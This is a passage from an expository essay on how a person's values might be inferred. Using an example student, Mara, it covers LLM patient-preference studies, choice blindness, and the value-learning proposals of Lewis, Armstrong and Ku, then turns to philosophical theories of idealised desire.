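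The same group later wrote that their results of around 70% came from data in which the patients had much the same preferences. Predicting the average patient was therefore almost the same as predicting each one. In a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), they generated 605 synthetic patients with varied preferences from a model of real patients' answers to a choice experiment about accepting a kidney transplant. GPT-4 predicted a held-out choice correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80.0% after seeing five. The follow-up doesn't report how often a rule that ignored the patient and picked the more popular kidney would have been right. Such a rule might have done quite well too, so we can attribute only the rise from 75.5% to 80.0% to the patient's own choices.

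Even an accurate account of someone's values is of no use to them if the advice they receive ignores it. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four language models as clinical advisers: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. He used two case descriptions, one about cancer and one about heart disease. He presented each case either with no stated preference or with one of 12 statements by the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each model recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

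The models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, which is 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. Basu's text also puts the shift at 3% to 7%, but that doesn't match his index. When a statement implied a more or less aggressive treatment, Gemini's ratings moved in the expected direction 62.5% of the time and DeepSeek's did so every time. Making GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before it reasoned about the case did not increase the shift. Making it score each treatment against those values seemed to help a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

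These results show that a model can mention a patient's values without acting on them much, but not how much it should have acted on them. Two of the models started at 2, so they could have moved down by only one point. A patient with chest pain may also need the same tests whatever she says about cost. The study used two cases, ran each once and relied on the models' own ratings, so it works best as a trial of the method. A larger version could ask doctors how much each statement should change the recommendation.

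### Answers that people make up on the spot

All these methods assume that a person already has an answer. Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the way of asking affects the result. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people tended to choose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win. When asked to price each bet, many of the same people priced the second higher. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding but replicated it. If a person's ranking depends on whether they choose or name a price, it is unclear which answer a predictor should match.

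Irrelevant numbers can also influence answers, as in the experiment with social security digits mentioned earlier. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that students with the highest final digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest about $16. Later experiments have often found weaker effects. Even a weak effect makes it harder to infer values, because an analyst may use money amounts to compare how strongly a person wants different things. Suppose we ask Mara whether a film is worth £2 to her, and then ask the most she would pay. If she says £4, but would have said £8 had we started with £20, neither figure reliably measures how much she wants to see the film.

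The evidence on the reasons people give for their choices is more unsettling. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. On some trials the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. In 2012 they and Thomas Strandberg reported a similar result for moral opinions. They secretly reversed the wording of two statements that people had just rated, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversals. Many then argued for the opposite of their original view.

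This weakens the case for dilemmas, which are supposed to reveal the reasons behind a choice. When Mara says she left her books because of a promise, she may be working out a plausible explanation, as her friends would.

Defenders of asking can point out that people don't construct their answers entirely on the spot. In Ariely's experiment, nearly everyone still offered more for the keyboard than for a cheaper trackball, whatever their digits. This suggests the students knew roughly how they ranked the goods and were unsure mainly about their dollar value. Park's participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks, which they could not have done if they had made them up at random. Repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the same question may lead someone to construct the same answer twice. Asking again in different words, or with a different starting number,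 would better test whether the answer comes from the person or from the question.

Preferences also vary in how settled they are. Most adults have had years to think about religion or politics, but few have thought about artificial nutrition. People are therefore most likely to construct a preference when asked about the unfamiliar choices that a patient preference predictor is meant for. Relying on human judgement doesn't avoid this problem, which also arises when surrogates or researchers ask healthy people what they would want in a coma.

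Another reply accepts that people construct their answers but denies that this makes the answers worthless. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued in 1999 that researchers should act less like archaeologists uncovering a preference and more like architects helping to build one. They proposed a "building code" to guard against common faults, such as neglecting an important trade-off. On Watson's definition, a person's values are what they would articulate in a cool moment, and they may well work out some of those values for the first time as they articulate them. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes attempts to help patients do this, using AI to guide them through a conversation about their values and the care that would fit them. It remains open whether Mara would stand by what she builds in such a conversation.

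Someone who helps a person form a preference can also bias it. In a later choice-blindness experiment, people who had accepted a swapped face became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. If a program tells Mara that she values learning most, she may come to agree, and her next answers will seem to confirm the prediction. A tester can guard against this by recording the prediction and hiding it from her until she has answered. An adviser helping her decide can't easily do the same, because the suggestion is part of the help.

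## Reading values from a model of the mind

Mara's choices and her answers are both behaviour, so an analyst has to guess at the thinking behind them. If we could examine the thinking itself, we might find that at eight o'clock she pictures the film as a rest and an evening of study as something she would be glad of later. We would then know what she was weighing as well as what she did. But brain states don't come labelled as beliefs, wishes or only habits, so someone has to decide which are which. In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis asked what would settle this if we knew every physical fact about a person. More recently, Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove the no-free-lunch theorem, and June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, have each tried to turn the task into a procedure for a computer.

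### Lewis and the physical facts about Karl

Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), imagines that we want to find out what a man called Karl believes and desires, and what his words mean. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) that we may use any physical fact about Karl, including his surroundings, his ancestry and what he would have done in other circumstances, as long as we don't describe it in mental terms. Lewis's solution is a set of six principles that a correct interpretation should come close to satisfying.

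- Charity: Karl believes and desires roughly what he ought to, given the life he has led.
- Rationalisation: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: on the meanings we assign to his words, he mostly tries to say what is true.
- Generativity: those meanings follow reasonably simple and uniform rules.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
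- Triangle: his beliefs and desires come out the same in his language and in ours.

Lewis first uses Charity and Rationalisation to infer Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and the evidence he has encountered. He then uses those beliefs and desires to work out what Karl's words mean. On this approach, we would interpret Mara's remark that learning matters more to her than films only after we had some idea of her attitudes on other grounds.

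Elliott thinks the 1974 paper has caused many misunderstandings, and reconstructs the theory from Lewis's later work. There the most important principles are those of fit, which connect beliefs and desires with what causes them and what they cause. In a version that Lewis himself called oversimplified, P(w) is how probable Karl thinks it, before any evidence, that the world is w, and U(w) is how much he wants it to be w. Given evidence e, the strength of his desire to do b is the average value of U over the worlds where he does b, weighted by probability:

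D(b | e) = Σ P(w | e, b) U(w).

P and U fit Karl if, after any evidence he might receive, he would choose an option that scores at least as high on this measure as any alternative. Elliott also requires that, if evidence e moves Karl from one mental state to another, the beliefs we assign to the second state be those we assign to the first, updated on e.

Lewis accepted that fit alone does not settle the answer, as the no-free-lunch theorem would lead us to expect. He therefore added principles of humanity, which favour attitudes that we would find reasonable in someone who had lived Karl's life. They count against attributing to Karl a basic craving for a saucer of mud, or a desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. They would also reject two of the earlier accounts of Mara, that she cares only about polishing her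 shoes and that she wanted a film on exactly those 15 dates. They are less useful for the question we started with, because a student could reasonably put either films or studying first.

Lewis doesn't require Karl to be perfectly rational either. Elliott stresses that the theory assumes "near-enough" rationality, which leaves room for error. So Mara's lapses don't refute the theory, but the simple model of P and U can't represent them well because it doesn't include intentions or changes in basic desires over time.

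The principles might also give the wrong result for an unusual person. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that we should interpret Karl by the scheme that works best for his kind, even if another scheme would suit him better alone. He compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. If a hardware state stores a number in register 17 in all the other calculators of that model, it does so in the defective one too, even though it no longer has its usual effects. Likewise, if Mara were in the state that constitutes a desire for fame in most people, she would desire fame even if she never acted on it. Lewis's view allows for desires that fail to move the person who has them, but it makes Mara's desires depend partly on what goes on in other people. Lewis calls it a compromise and admits that it may be unclear which group is a person's kind.

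Two schemes may also fit equally well. In one, Mara puts studying first and gives in to temptation, and in the other she puts films first and makes plans to flatter herself. Lewis says her attitudes are then indeterminate where the schemes conflict. We could credit her only with what both schemes agree on, perhaps that she cares about films and learning, or, more boldly, with everything that either assigns to her. He did not think that interpretation is always this indeterminate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a stronger view, which it traces to W. V. Quine, that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

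*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* points out that Lewis's principles define belief, desire and meaning, but also include the empirical claim that most people have systems of attitudes that roughly satisfy the definition. If Mara's likings change as much with context as Infante and colleagues suspect, there may be no system that satisfies it closely enough to count as hers.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

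The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes Armstrong's 2019 research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which a machine does most of the inference, and its builders supply the assumptions and the method of synthesis. The agenda's aim is a utility function that adequately represents one person's preferences at roughly one moment. Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects it to be more stable than a set of conflicting preferences in someone who could modify themselves.

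Armstrong starts with what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another when they differ in a single respect and everything else stays the same. The person makes this judgement within their own mental model of a situation. Mara might picture her evening and think that a film would be more restful, or picture the exam and think that it would be worse to fail. Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly she holds it. Armstrong says openly that treating these states as preferences is a normative assumption; facts about the brain don't require it.

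To find partial preferences, we need to know what the parts of a mental model stand for. Armstrong would look for variables in the brain that predict variables in the world. If a pattern in Mara's brain appears when her textbook is in front of her and when she is about to ask where it is, the pattern probably represents the book. But a brain has so many possible patterns that an analyst could find one to match almost anything, so the analyst has to exclude patterns contrived to fit.

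At any moment Mara has only a few such models in mind. Armstrong fills in the rest with one-step hypotheticals, short questions that Mara could answer without much change in her state of mind, such as "Would you rather study tonight if the exam were tomorrow?" A ten-minute story about a student who failed would be unsuitable because it might create the preference that the analyst was trying to find. If her answer draws on several models at once, the analyst has to separate them. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where a person's concepts may no longer apply. With a complete model of Mara's brain, we could calculate her answers without asking her.

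The next step is to group similar preferences, extend each one to situations Mara has never considered, put them on a common scale and combine them. This synthesis removes preferences that rest on false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the synthesis keeps the wishes for happiness and respect and removes the wish to date that person.

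Extending a preference may be the hardest part. One reader told Armstrong that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to decide which physical systems have them, and that standard machine learning could hardly decide this for him. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do this, and said the problem was part of working out what people's concepts refer to. He classifies the problem correctly, but that does not make it easier, because the reader's own concept may not determine an answer.

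Meta-preferences then change the weights. If Mara wishes she cared less about comfort, her preferences for comfort lose weight, though a weak wish need not override a strong preference. She may also have views about the synthesis itself, for instance that it should favour simple principles. To prevent circularity, each meta-preference may refer only to those below it in an ordering. Armstrong had no full solution for meta-preferences that refer to themselves. The most awkward example is the common tendency to reject any account of one's values because someone else imposed it.

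### The toy model in numbers

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes (rubes) and blue eggs (bleggs) into separate bins. When someone asks the robot to compare two places for an object, its answers imply the following average weights.

| Partial preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
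| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |

No utility function can match all three weights for rubes. If the right bin is 12 better than the floor and the floor is 12 better than the wrong bin, the right bin should be 24 better than the wrong one, but the robot's answer is 20. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, gives a rule for compromising. We choose the utilities that minimise the sum, over all partial preferences, of

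weight × (difference in utility − weight)².

The weight appears twice because Armstrong takes it to measure both how much better one outcome is and how much it matters to get the comparison right. Let the right bin be worth x, the floor 0 and the wrong bin −x. For rubes we minimise

20(2x − 20)² + 12(x − 12)² + 12(x − 12)²,

which is smallest when 208x = 2,176, or x = 10.46. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60.

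One of the robot's two meta-preferences, with weight 1, is that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. This moves every weight by 1 towards the other column, so the rube weights become 19, 11 and 11 and the blegg weights 18, 10 and 10. Repeating the calculation gives values of 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. If the meta-preference had a weight of 1.5, the two values would be equal.

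The other meta-preference, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It removes some preferences about a conveyor belt that carries objects out of the room, which had produced an odd result. The robot never compares a blegg on the belt with a blegg on the floor, so the method gives the two groups of outcomes the same average value. A blegg at the start of the belt therefore gets a positive value, even though the robot cares only that the blegg doesn't move further along. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this kind of gap, and the method has filled it with a number that came from no one's preferences. Armstrong's robot avoids the result only because it has a meta-preference against it.

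The rule deals with circular preferences in a similar way. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* allows for someone who thinks Australia's cities get nicer going clockwise along the coast, and who therefore ranks every city above itself. If all the weights are equal, the rule makes the cities equally good. That is a reasonable default, but it treats this person as indifferent between the cities when they never expressed indifference.

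The same arithmetic applies to Mara. Suppose she prefers films for their restfulness with weight 3, and studying for what she learns with weight 2. When two partial preferences rank the same pair in opposite orders, the rule sets the difference in utility to the difference between the weights, so films come out ahead by 1. Suppose she also wishes, with weight 2, that she cared less about rest. This reduces the 3 to 1, and studying comes out ahead by 1. If the wish had weight 0.5, films would still be ahead. The result therefore depends on how much one unit of meta-preference takes off an ordinary preference, and Armstrong chose a rate of one for one.

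The robot's preferences, like Mara's, depend on when it is asked. Before it starts work, it says it doesn't mind whether it or a second robot sorts the objects. Halfway through, it wants to have achieved at least as much as the other robot. Armstrong calls this an identity preference and represents it by a smoothed version of the smaller of 2A and A + B, where A is what the robot has achieved and B is what the other has. While A is below B, raising A by 1 adds about 2 to the total and raising B adds almost nothing. Once A is above B, both count equally. If the robot has a meta-preference for going by what it will later feel, the synthesis can correct its earlier ignorance. Without one, the designers have to choose a default. The same choice would arise between Mara's week-old plans and her evening choices, and her mental models would settle it only if they included a view on which to trust.

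### Ku's decision algorithm

Armstrong's method builds a utility function from separate judgements. Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, tries to identify a whole system of decision-making in the brain. According to *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it, down to a low level of physical detail. Ku wrote the procedure as a program, in a language based on set theory, to force herself to be precise. For Mara, the procedure would run as follows.

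1. List possible decision algorithms, which describe her in terms of degrees of belief and preferences instead of bare physical states.
2. Keep those whose structure mirrors the causal structure of her brain. If an algorithm has a belief that leads to an intention, some state of her brain must lead to another in the same way, for every possible input.
3. Among these, favour algorithms that compress her behaviour into a short description and are charitable, in that they make her coherent and good at pursuing her ends.
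4. Give the contents of the chosen algorithm a meaning, starting from her sensations.
5. Find her higher-order criteria, the standards by which she decides what to value or how to decide.
6. Simulate many ways in which she might continue to think and develop. Give more weight to the values of those continuations that better satisfy her criteria without unrelated distortion, and combine them.

The second and third steps have to exclude the degenerate accounts of Mara. Requiring a causal match rules out the shoe-polishing account, because nothing in her brain represents polished shoes as her only goal. It does not rule out the account with every sign reversed, which can match the same brain states and is about as short, so only the charity requirement rules that one out. Too much charity would also be a mistake, because the most charitable account is that she never errs. The result therefore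 depends on how the procedure weighs the requirements, and we could know all the physical facts about Mara without knowing the right balance.

Higher-order criteria have the same role in Ku's theory as meta-preferences have in Armstrong's, but they have more authority. Ku says that a person's conscious desires and first-order views matter little unless they are endorsed by the standards the person implicitly relies on in reflection. If Mara is wondering whether to care less about films, she might ask whether she would admire a friend who lived as she does. The standard behind that question would then count for more than her enjoyment of films. Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here too, so we need a reason to let these standards override her other attitudes. Ku's reason is that a person already uses them to settle such questions. That works for someone who reflects in this way, but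 less well for Frankfurt's wanton, who has no such standards.

Ku at first tried to extract the criteria from the brain and apply them directly. She came to think the brain was too messy for this, so the last step relies on simulations.

### Distortion and the outside world

The environment in which we simulate Mara will influence what she comes to value. A month alone with her books might leave her longing for films, or so used to studying that she forgets why she liked films. Ku wants to discount such changes so that the result reflects Mara's own dispositions rather than someone else's.

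A reader asked how to tell which changes are distortions. He said that what is a bias in one person may be a taste in another, and that much of people's individuality lies in the quirks that a theory of rationality would remove. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in someone's values that doesn't come from satisfying their higher-order criteria. She expects noise, biases and mere associations to qualify, but they aren't part of the definition. She also doesn't expect one set of norms to suit every agent, so a person keeps any quirk that their own criteria approve of.

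Her answer doesn't quite settle the question, because the result depends on Mara's criteria. A change of mind after a holiday is legitimate if those criteria include "trust what you feel after a good rest", and a distortion if they don't. The earlier step that identified her criteria relied on charity, so an analyst who finds it more reasonable to trust rested judgement may be more likely to conclude that Mara trusts it too.

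Another reader asked whether we can find out what someone wants by looking only inside their head. He compared a brain to a thermostat with a metal strip that opens and closes a switch. Unless we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, we can't say what temperature the thermostat is working towards. Desires might be similar, since they concern the world and not only the brain.

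Ku replied that the simplest minds refer only to their own sensory states, and that a more complex mind comes to refer to outside things through the way it reasons. If Mara uses a thought as though it stood for whatever causes certain sights and sounds, then the thought means "the cause of these sensations", and her surroundings determine which object that is. In Ku's view, the meaning is a rule in her head for picking out an object in any possible world. Meaning also involves more than the objects picked out, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals and still mean different things.

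Lewis took a similar position. He borrowed an example from Saul Kripke, in which Pierre has heard that a city called Londres is pretty. The city is London, but if Pierre had been in the same mental state and the name had reached him from Bristol, his belief would have been about Bristol. For Lewis, the belief that guides Pierre's behaviour is the same in both cases. In *Lewis on intentionality*, Stalnaker questions whether we need this kind of content, and argues that Lewis's theory doesn't provide a version that does what philosophers expect of it. The dispute may matter less for inferring values than it seems, because even if the content of Mara's wish to pass her course depends only on what is in her head, anyone who wants to help her has to find out which course it is.

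The reader then asked who is supposed to find an account in terms of beliefs and desires a better explanation. A being that knew the position of every particle could predict Mara perfectly without mentioning what she wants. The reader would want such a being to model him by his own standards of what counts as a belief or a desire. A commenter on Armstrong's agenda goes further and argues that once we have specified a procedure and a model of a person, no "actual preferences" remain to check it against. Lewis's answer to the first worry was that ordinary psychology, the assumptions by which people understand each other every day, fixes what "belief" and "desire" mean, so its standards are the right ones to apply.

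### Where the normative assumptions enter

All three proposals use information that behaviour alone would not provide and add premises about what counts as wanting or valuing something. The table compares them.

| | Lewis | Armstrong | Ku |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the analyst knows | All the physical facts | The person's mental models, or good evidence about them | A complete causal model of the brain and the world |
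| What the method identifies | The system of beliefs and desires that best fits the person's kind | Partial preferences and their weights | A decision algorithm and its higher-order criteria |
| Main normative premises | People are near enough rational, and want things that we can make sense of | Judgements in brief, ordinary states of mind count as preferences, and a default rule combines them | Charity selects the algorithm, and higher-order criteria have authority over other desires |
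| Treatment of conflict | Indeterminate if the best schemes tie | A weighted compromise | Resolved by the person's criteria as far as possible |

Lewis's premises are the least controversial, partly because he wanted to know what beliefs and desires are, not what anyone should do. On his theory, a desire that Mara hates is as real as one she is proud of. Armstrong and Ku also need premises about authority, because they want a machine to act on the result.

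Armstrong and Ku disagree about how far to depart from the person as she is now. Armstrong avoids long reflection because people's views may drift as they think, and where they end up may depend more on the steps they took than on where they started. Ku uses simulated reflection but tries to filter out the drift. Armstrong's method is more likely to preserve an attitude that Mara holds strongly but would reject on reflection, while Ku's is more likely to replace it with one that Mara today would not recognise.

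### Predicting a person without understanding them

Some models of the mind can already predict real people's choices. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did in almost every experiment. But accurate prediction does not guarantee that such a model contains an account of what people value that we could simply extract.

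Perfect prediction would still leave beliefs and values entangled. Suppose Mara's exam may go ahead or be cancelled, and consider two accounts of her.

| | Chance that the exam goes ahead | Value of studying if it does | Value of studying if not | Value of a film if it does | Value of a film if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 50% | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Second account | 20% | 25 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

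On both accounts, studying has an expected value of 5 and a film 4, so Mara studies. Both also predict that she will study if she learns that the exam will go ahead, and watch a film if she learns that it won't. We can construct such an account for any beliefs that give both outcomes some chance. If we divide an outcome's probability by some number and multiply the value of everything that happens in it by the same number, someone who always takes the best option behaves as before. Offering Mara a bet on the exam would not distinguish the two accounts, because on the second account money is also worth more to her if the exam goes ahead.

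The second account is implausible because it makes a film four times as valuable when the exam is on. Lewis's principles of humanity would rule it out for that reason, but a predictor is equally accurate with either account. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, uses the example of a person bidding for chocolate to make the general point that preferences and biases contain more information than behaviour does. A model trained only to predict behaviour can therefore succeed completely without representing that extra information.

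Examining the predictor's internal variables does not solve this problem, because they are whatever helped it to predict and need not correspond to anything in Mara's brain. Ku's procedure would look for a causal match with the brain, a match that Centaur's builders did not need.

A predictive model may still suggest descriptions of people's values for them to assess. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz 2026) puts a preference model's inferences into ordinary language. In head-to-head comparisons, participants preferred the resulting profiles of their preferences and judged the method's predictions more accurate. This is evidence about attribution as well as prediction, because participants could reject a profile that described them badly, but it is limited given what the choice-blindness experiments found.

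### What it would take to run either method on Mara

Ku's procedure needs a causal model of a whole human brain, or a working emulation of one. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how each connection behaves. The computation is also out of reach. Ku believes the only uncomputable part of her program is the measure of how far a description can be compressed, and that a finite approximation could replace it. But she concedes that the computation needed for the rest may grow faster than exponentially. When she answered readers' questions, about 42% of the program's procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because ordinary computers can't run code written for an infinitely powerful machine.

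Armstrong's agenda requires less, but nobody has carried it out on a person either. He wanted to base his toy model on a real machine-learning system with overlapping, slightly contradictory models. He could not find a suitable one, so he invented the robot and its weights. When he published the first draft, he put the chance that the agenda offered a possible route to safe AI at 10% or a little more. He wrote that reading a partial preference directly from the brain would require some "future super-version of fMRI".

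Until then, he would treat what people say as evidence of their mental models when they are likely to be honest. Anyone who tried this with Mara today would again have to ask her questions, though Armstrong's theory gives some guidance on which ones. They should be short, about familiar situations, and phrased in several ways so that the variation in her answers shows how firmly she holds each preference. The theory also suggests asking her directly how much weight her wish to care less about rest should have against her desire for rest, since changing that weight changed the result of the toy calculation.

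## Moving from present attitudes to considered values

Even a perfect account of what Mara wants tonight would include some wants that she would give up if she understood her situation better. Idealisation replaces a person's present attitudes with those they would have under improved conditions, such as full information. Many philosophers think that these improved attitudes determine what is good for someone. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supports this view with two cases. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart because she doesn't know that they are incompatible, and marrying him would do her no good. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but would love it if they tried it, so a thing can be good for a person who doesn't want it.

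*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls the general view idealising subjectivism. It holds that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure. The word "because" separates the view from realism. A realist may also expect a fully informed Mara to value the right things, but thinks the information would show her what was valuable anyway. An idealising subjectivist thinks those things are valuable because she would value them if she were fully informed.

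### From modest corrections to radical ones

Carlsmith lists eight cases in which a person's attitudes seem to need correcting. In the simplest, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Once Alfred learns this, he stops caring about the robot, and nothing deeper in him has to change. Mara makes the same kind of mistake when she thinks that Thursday's test is next week. Denny's case goes slightly further, because he already knows the relevant fact, that $10,000 would save several lives. He is inclined to spend the money on a grand piano, but would donate it if he imagined those lives more vividly.

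Knowing where a want came from doesn't determine whether to keep it. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. Mara might learn that she studies mostly out of guilt, because her mother had to leave school at 15. She might then care less about her course, or decide that her mother's history is a good reason to care.

Other cases involve conflict. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and pays for each swap. She can stop losing money by dropping any one of the three preferences. Harriet has a sadistic wish for her co-worker to fail, and wishes she didn't have it. Removing the sadistic wish means siding with one of her desires against another. Most of us would gladly do that, but no fact about the co-worker requires it.

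Carlsmith suspects that idealisation is appealing partly because people picture only cases like Alfred's, where facts alone can correct the person. Harriet's and Francene's cases also require a rule about which attitudes should give way, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Five accounts of the improved person

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive or result from "cognitive psychotherapy". In this treatment, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at suitable moments, without anyone praising, rewarding or lecturing them. If Mara's dread of exams came from one harsh teacher, she might lose it by dwelling on how rarely she has failed since. Allan Gibbard later objected that the treatment can also destroy harmless desires. Someone who vividly pictured what goes on in people's digestive systems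 might no longer want to eat in company.

On Peter Railton's 1986 account, someone's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Because the account separates the adviser from the person advised, it avoids concluding that Mara has no reason to study. A fully informed Mara would have no reason to, since she would already know everything on her course, but she could still want the actual Mara to study.

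Michael Smith's adviser must also be fully rational. Smith (2009) holds that when people judge something desirable in certain circumstances, they believe they would want it in those circumstances if they were beyond all rational criticism. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he takes full rationality to include having a coherent and unified set of desires, and he expects all fully rational people to come to want the same things for any given circumstances.

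Smith's account was meant to solve a puzzle he set out in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). Moral judgements seem to be beliefs and seem to motivate people, but motivation requires desire, and no belief about the world guarantees a desire. The connection is easier to understand if a moral judgement is a belief about what one would want if fully rational, because someone who holds that belief without a corresponding desire is irrational by their own standard. Smith notes that this could be the right account of what people mean even if, as error theorists say, no such judgement is true.

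David Lewis, whose theory of interpretation the last section described, sets a less demanding condition. In Lewis (1999), *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his part of the symposium, he counts something as a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance with it. Who "we" are depends on how many people share the disposition, and in the extreme case "we" means only the speaker. Learning is a value for Mara if, after imagining life with and without it as fully as she can, she would want to want it. She need not know every fact or have consistent desires. Lewis denies that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed, but admits that his theory comes "too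 close for comfort" to implying this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) is a plan for what a very powerful AI should do, rather than a definition of value. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. People's wishes about how the extrapolation should be done would guide the process.

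| Account | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | The person's temperament, and how their desires respond to facts | Desires that repeated, vivid information would remove or produce |
| Railton | The character and circumstances of the person advised | The adviser's information and reasoning |
| Smith | The circumstances under judgement | The adviser's beliefs, and any desires that don't fit together |
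| Lewis | Whatever vivid imagining leaves alone | How fully the person imagines the thing, and so what they desire to desire |
| Yudkowsky | The person's present wishes about what to become, as a starting point | Knowledge, speed of thought, character and social development |

The accounts can disagree about Mara. Suppose her liking for undemanding films survives any amount of information, but she wishes she didn't have it. Brandt would count the liking as rational. Lewis would not count such films among her values, because she doesn't want to want them. Sobel reports that Smith asked in 1994 why a follower of Hume should go by second-order desires instead of whichever desire is stronger. Watson made much the same objection to Frankfurt.

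### Whether one person could survey every life

Full information is hard to imagine. To compare the lives open to Mara, the adviser has to know what living each one would be like. In Sobel's example, someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. We could give the adviser written reports instead, but reports may not convey what an experience is like. We could also wipe her memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end, but she would then have to judge the lives with whatever tastes she had by then.

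Connie Rosati raised this last difficulty in 1995. What a life is like depends on the traits of the person living it, and some traits exclude each other. An evening spent working through proofs feels different to a patient person than to one who is easily bored. Nobody can be both at once, so an adviser who is patient when she compares the two lives may fail to appreciate what life is like for the easily bored person.

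These objections are strong against an adviser who ranks all possible lives, but Mara rarely needs such an adviser. She has spent many evenings on films and several on studying, so she can compare the two for tonight without having experienced very different lives. The objections do apply if she is considering leaving her course to work in the film industry, because each life would change her tastes. Sobel, who helped develop this kind of objection, still thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible theories of well-being.

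### Why a non-realist should idealise at all

In the 2005 article that Sobel was replying to, David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that attitudes create value should want to improve the attitudes first. We charge a watch's battery because a working watch is more likely to show the right time. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make it wrong. A realist has an obvious reason to want Mara well informed, since information makes her attitudes more likely to match what is valuable. Enoch argues that a subjectivist has no such reason.

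The subjectivist could answer that informed desires give more believable results. Enoch thinks this is ad hoc without some further rationale, since we could invent many theories that give the same results. The subjectivist could also answer that people ordinarily try to understand an option better before they trust their desire for it. Enoch replies that they do so because they implicitly believe in values that are independent of them, even if that belief is false. He allows an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many prominent idealisers do this, so Enoch's conclusion covers fewer people than it first seems to.

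Sobel's main reply compares idealisation to a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might rinse their mouth between samples and vary the order, so that they respond to the ice cream itself rather than to lingering tastes. We can take these precautions without thinking that any flavour is objectively best. Information similarly helps people respond to what an option is really like. A desire that rests on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. Sobel borrows Henry Sidgwick's phrase "perfect forecast" for what the idealised person needs.

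This is a good reason to correct Mara's beliefs about tonight. If she wants to see a film because she has confused it with another one, she doesn't want this film as it is. But the reply only lets a non-realist justify improving a person's forecasts, and the other changes idealisers make need another argument. A perfect forecast would not show which preference Francene should drop, or why Harriet's second-order desire should win. Gibbard's diner is also a problem, because accurate information could end his wish to eat with friends without showing that he had wanted anything other than dinner.

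### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith's objections start from the assumption that a person's beliefs, habits and wants are tangled together, with no separately stored goal. If people had such a goal, as a machine might, we could add any amount of knowledge and check that the goal had not changed. But the procedure is supposed to produce a person's values from this mixture, so we can't check it by asking whether it left those values intact.

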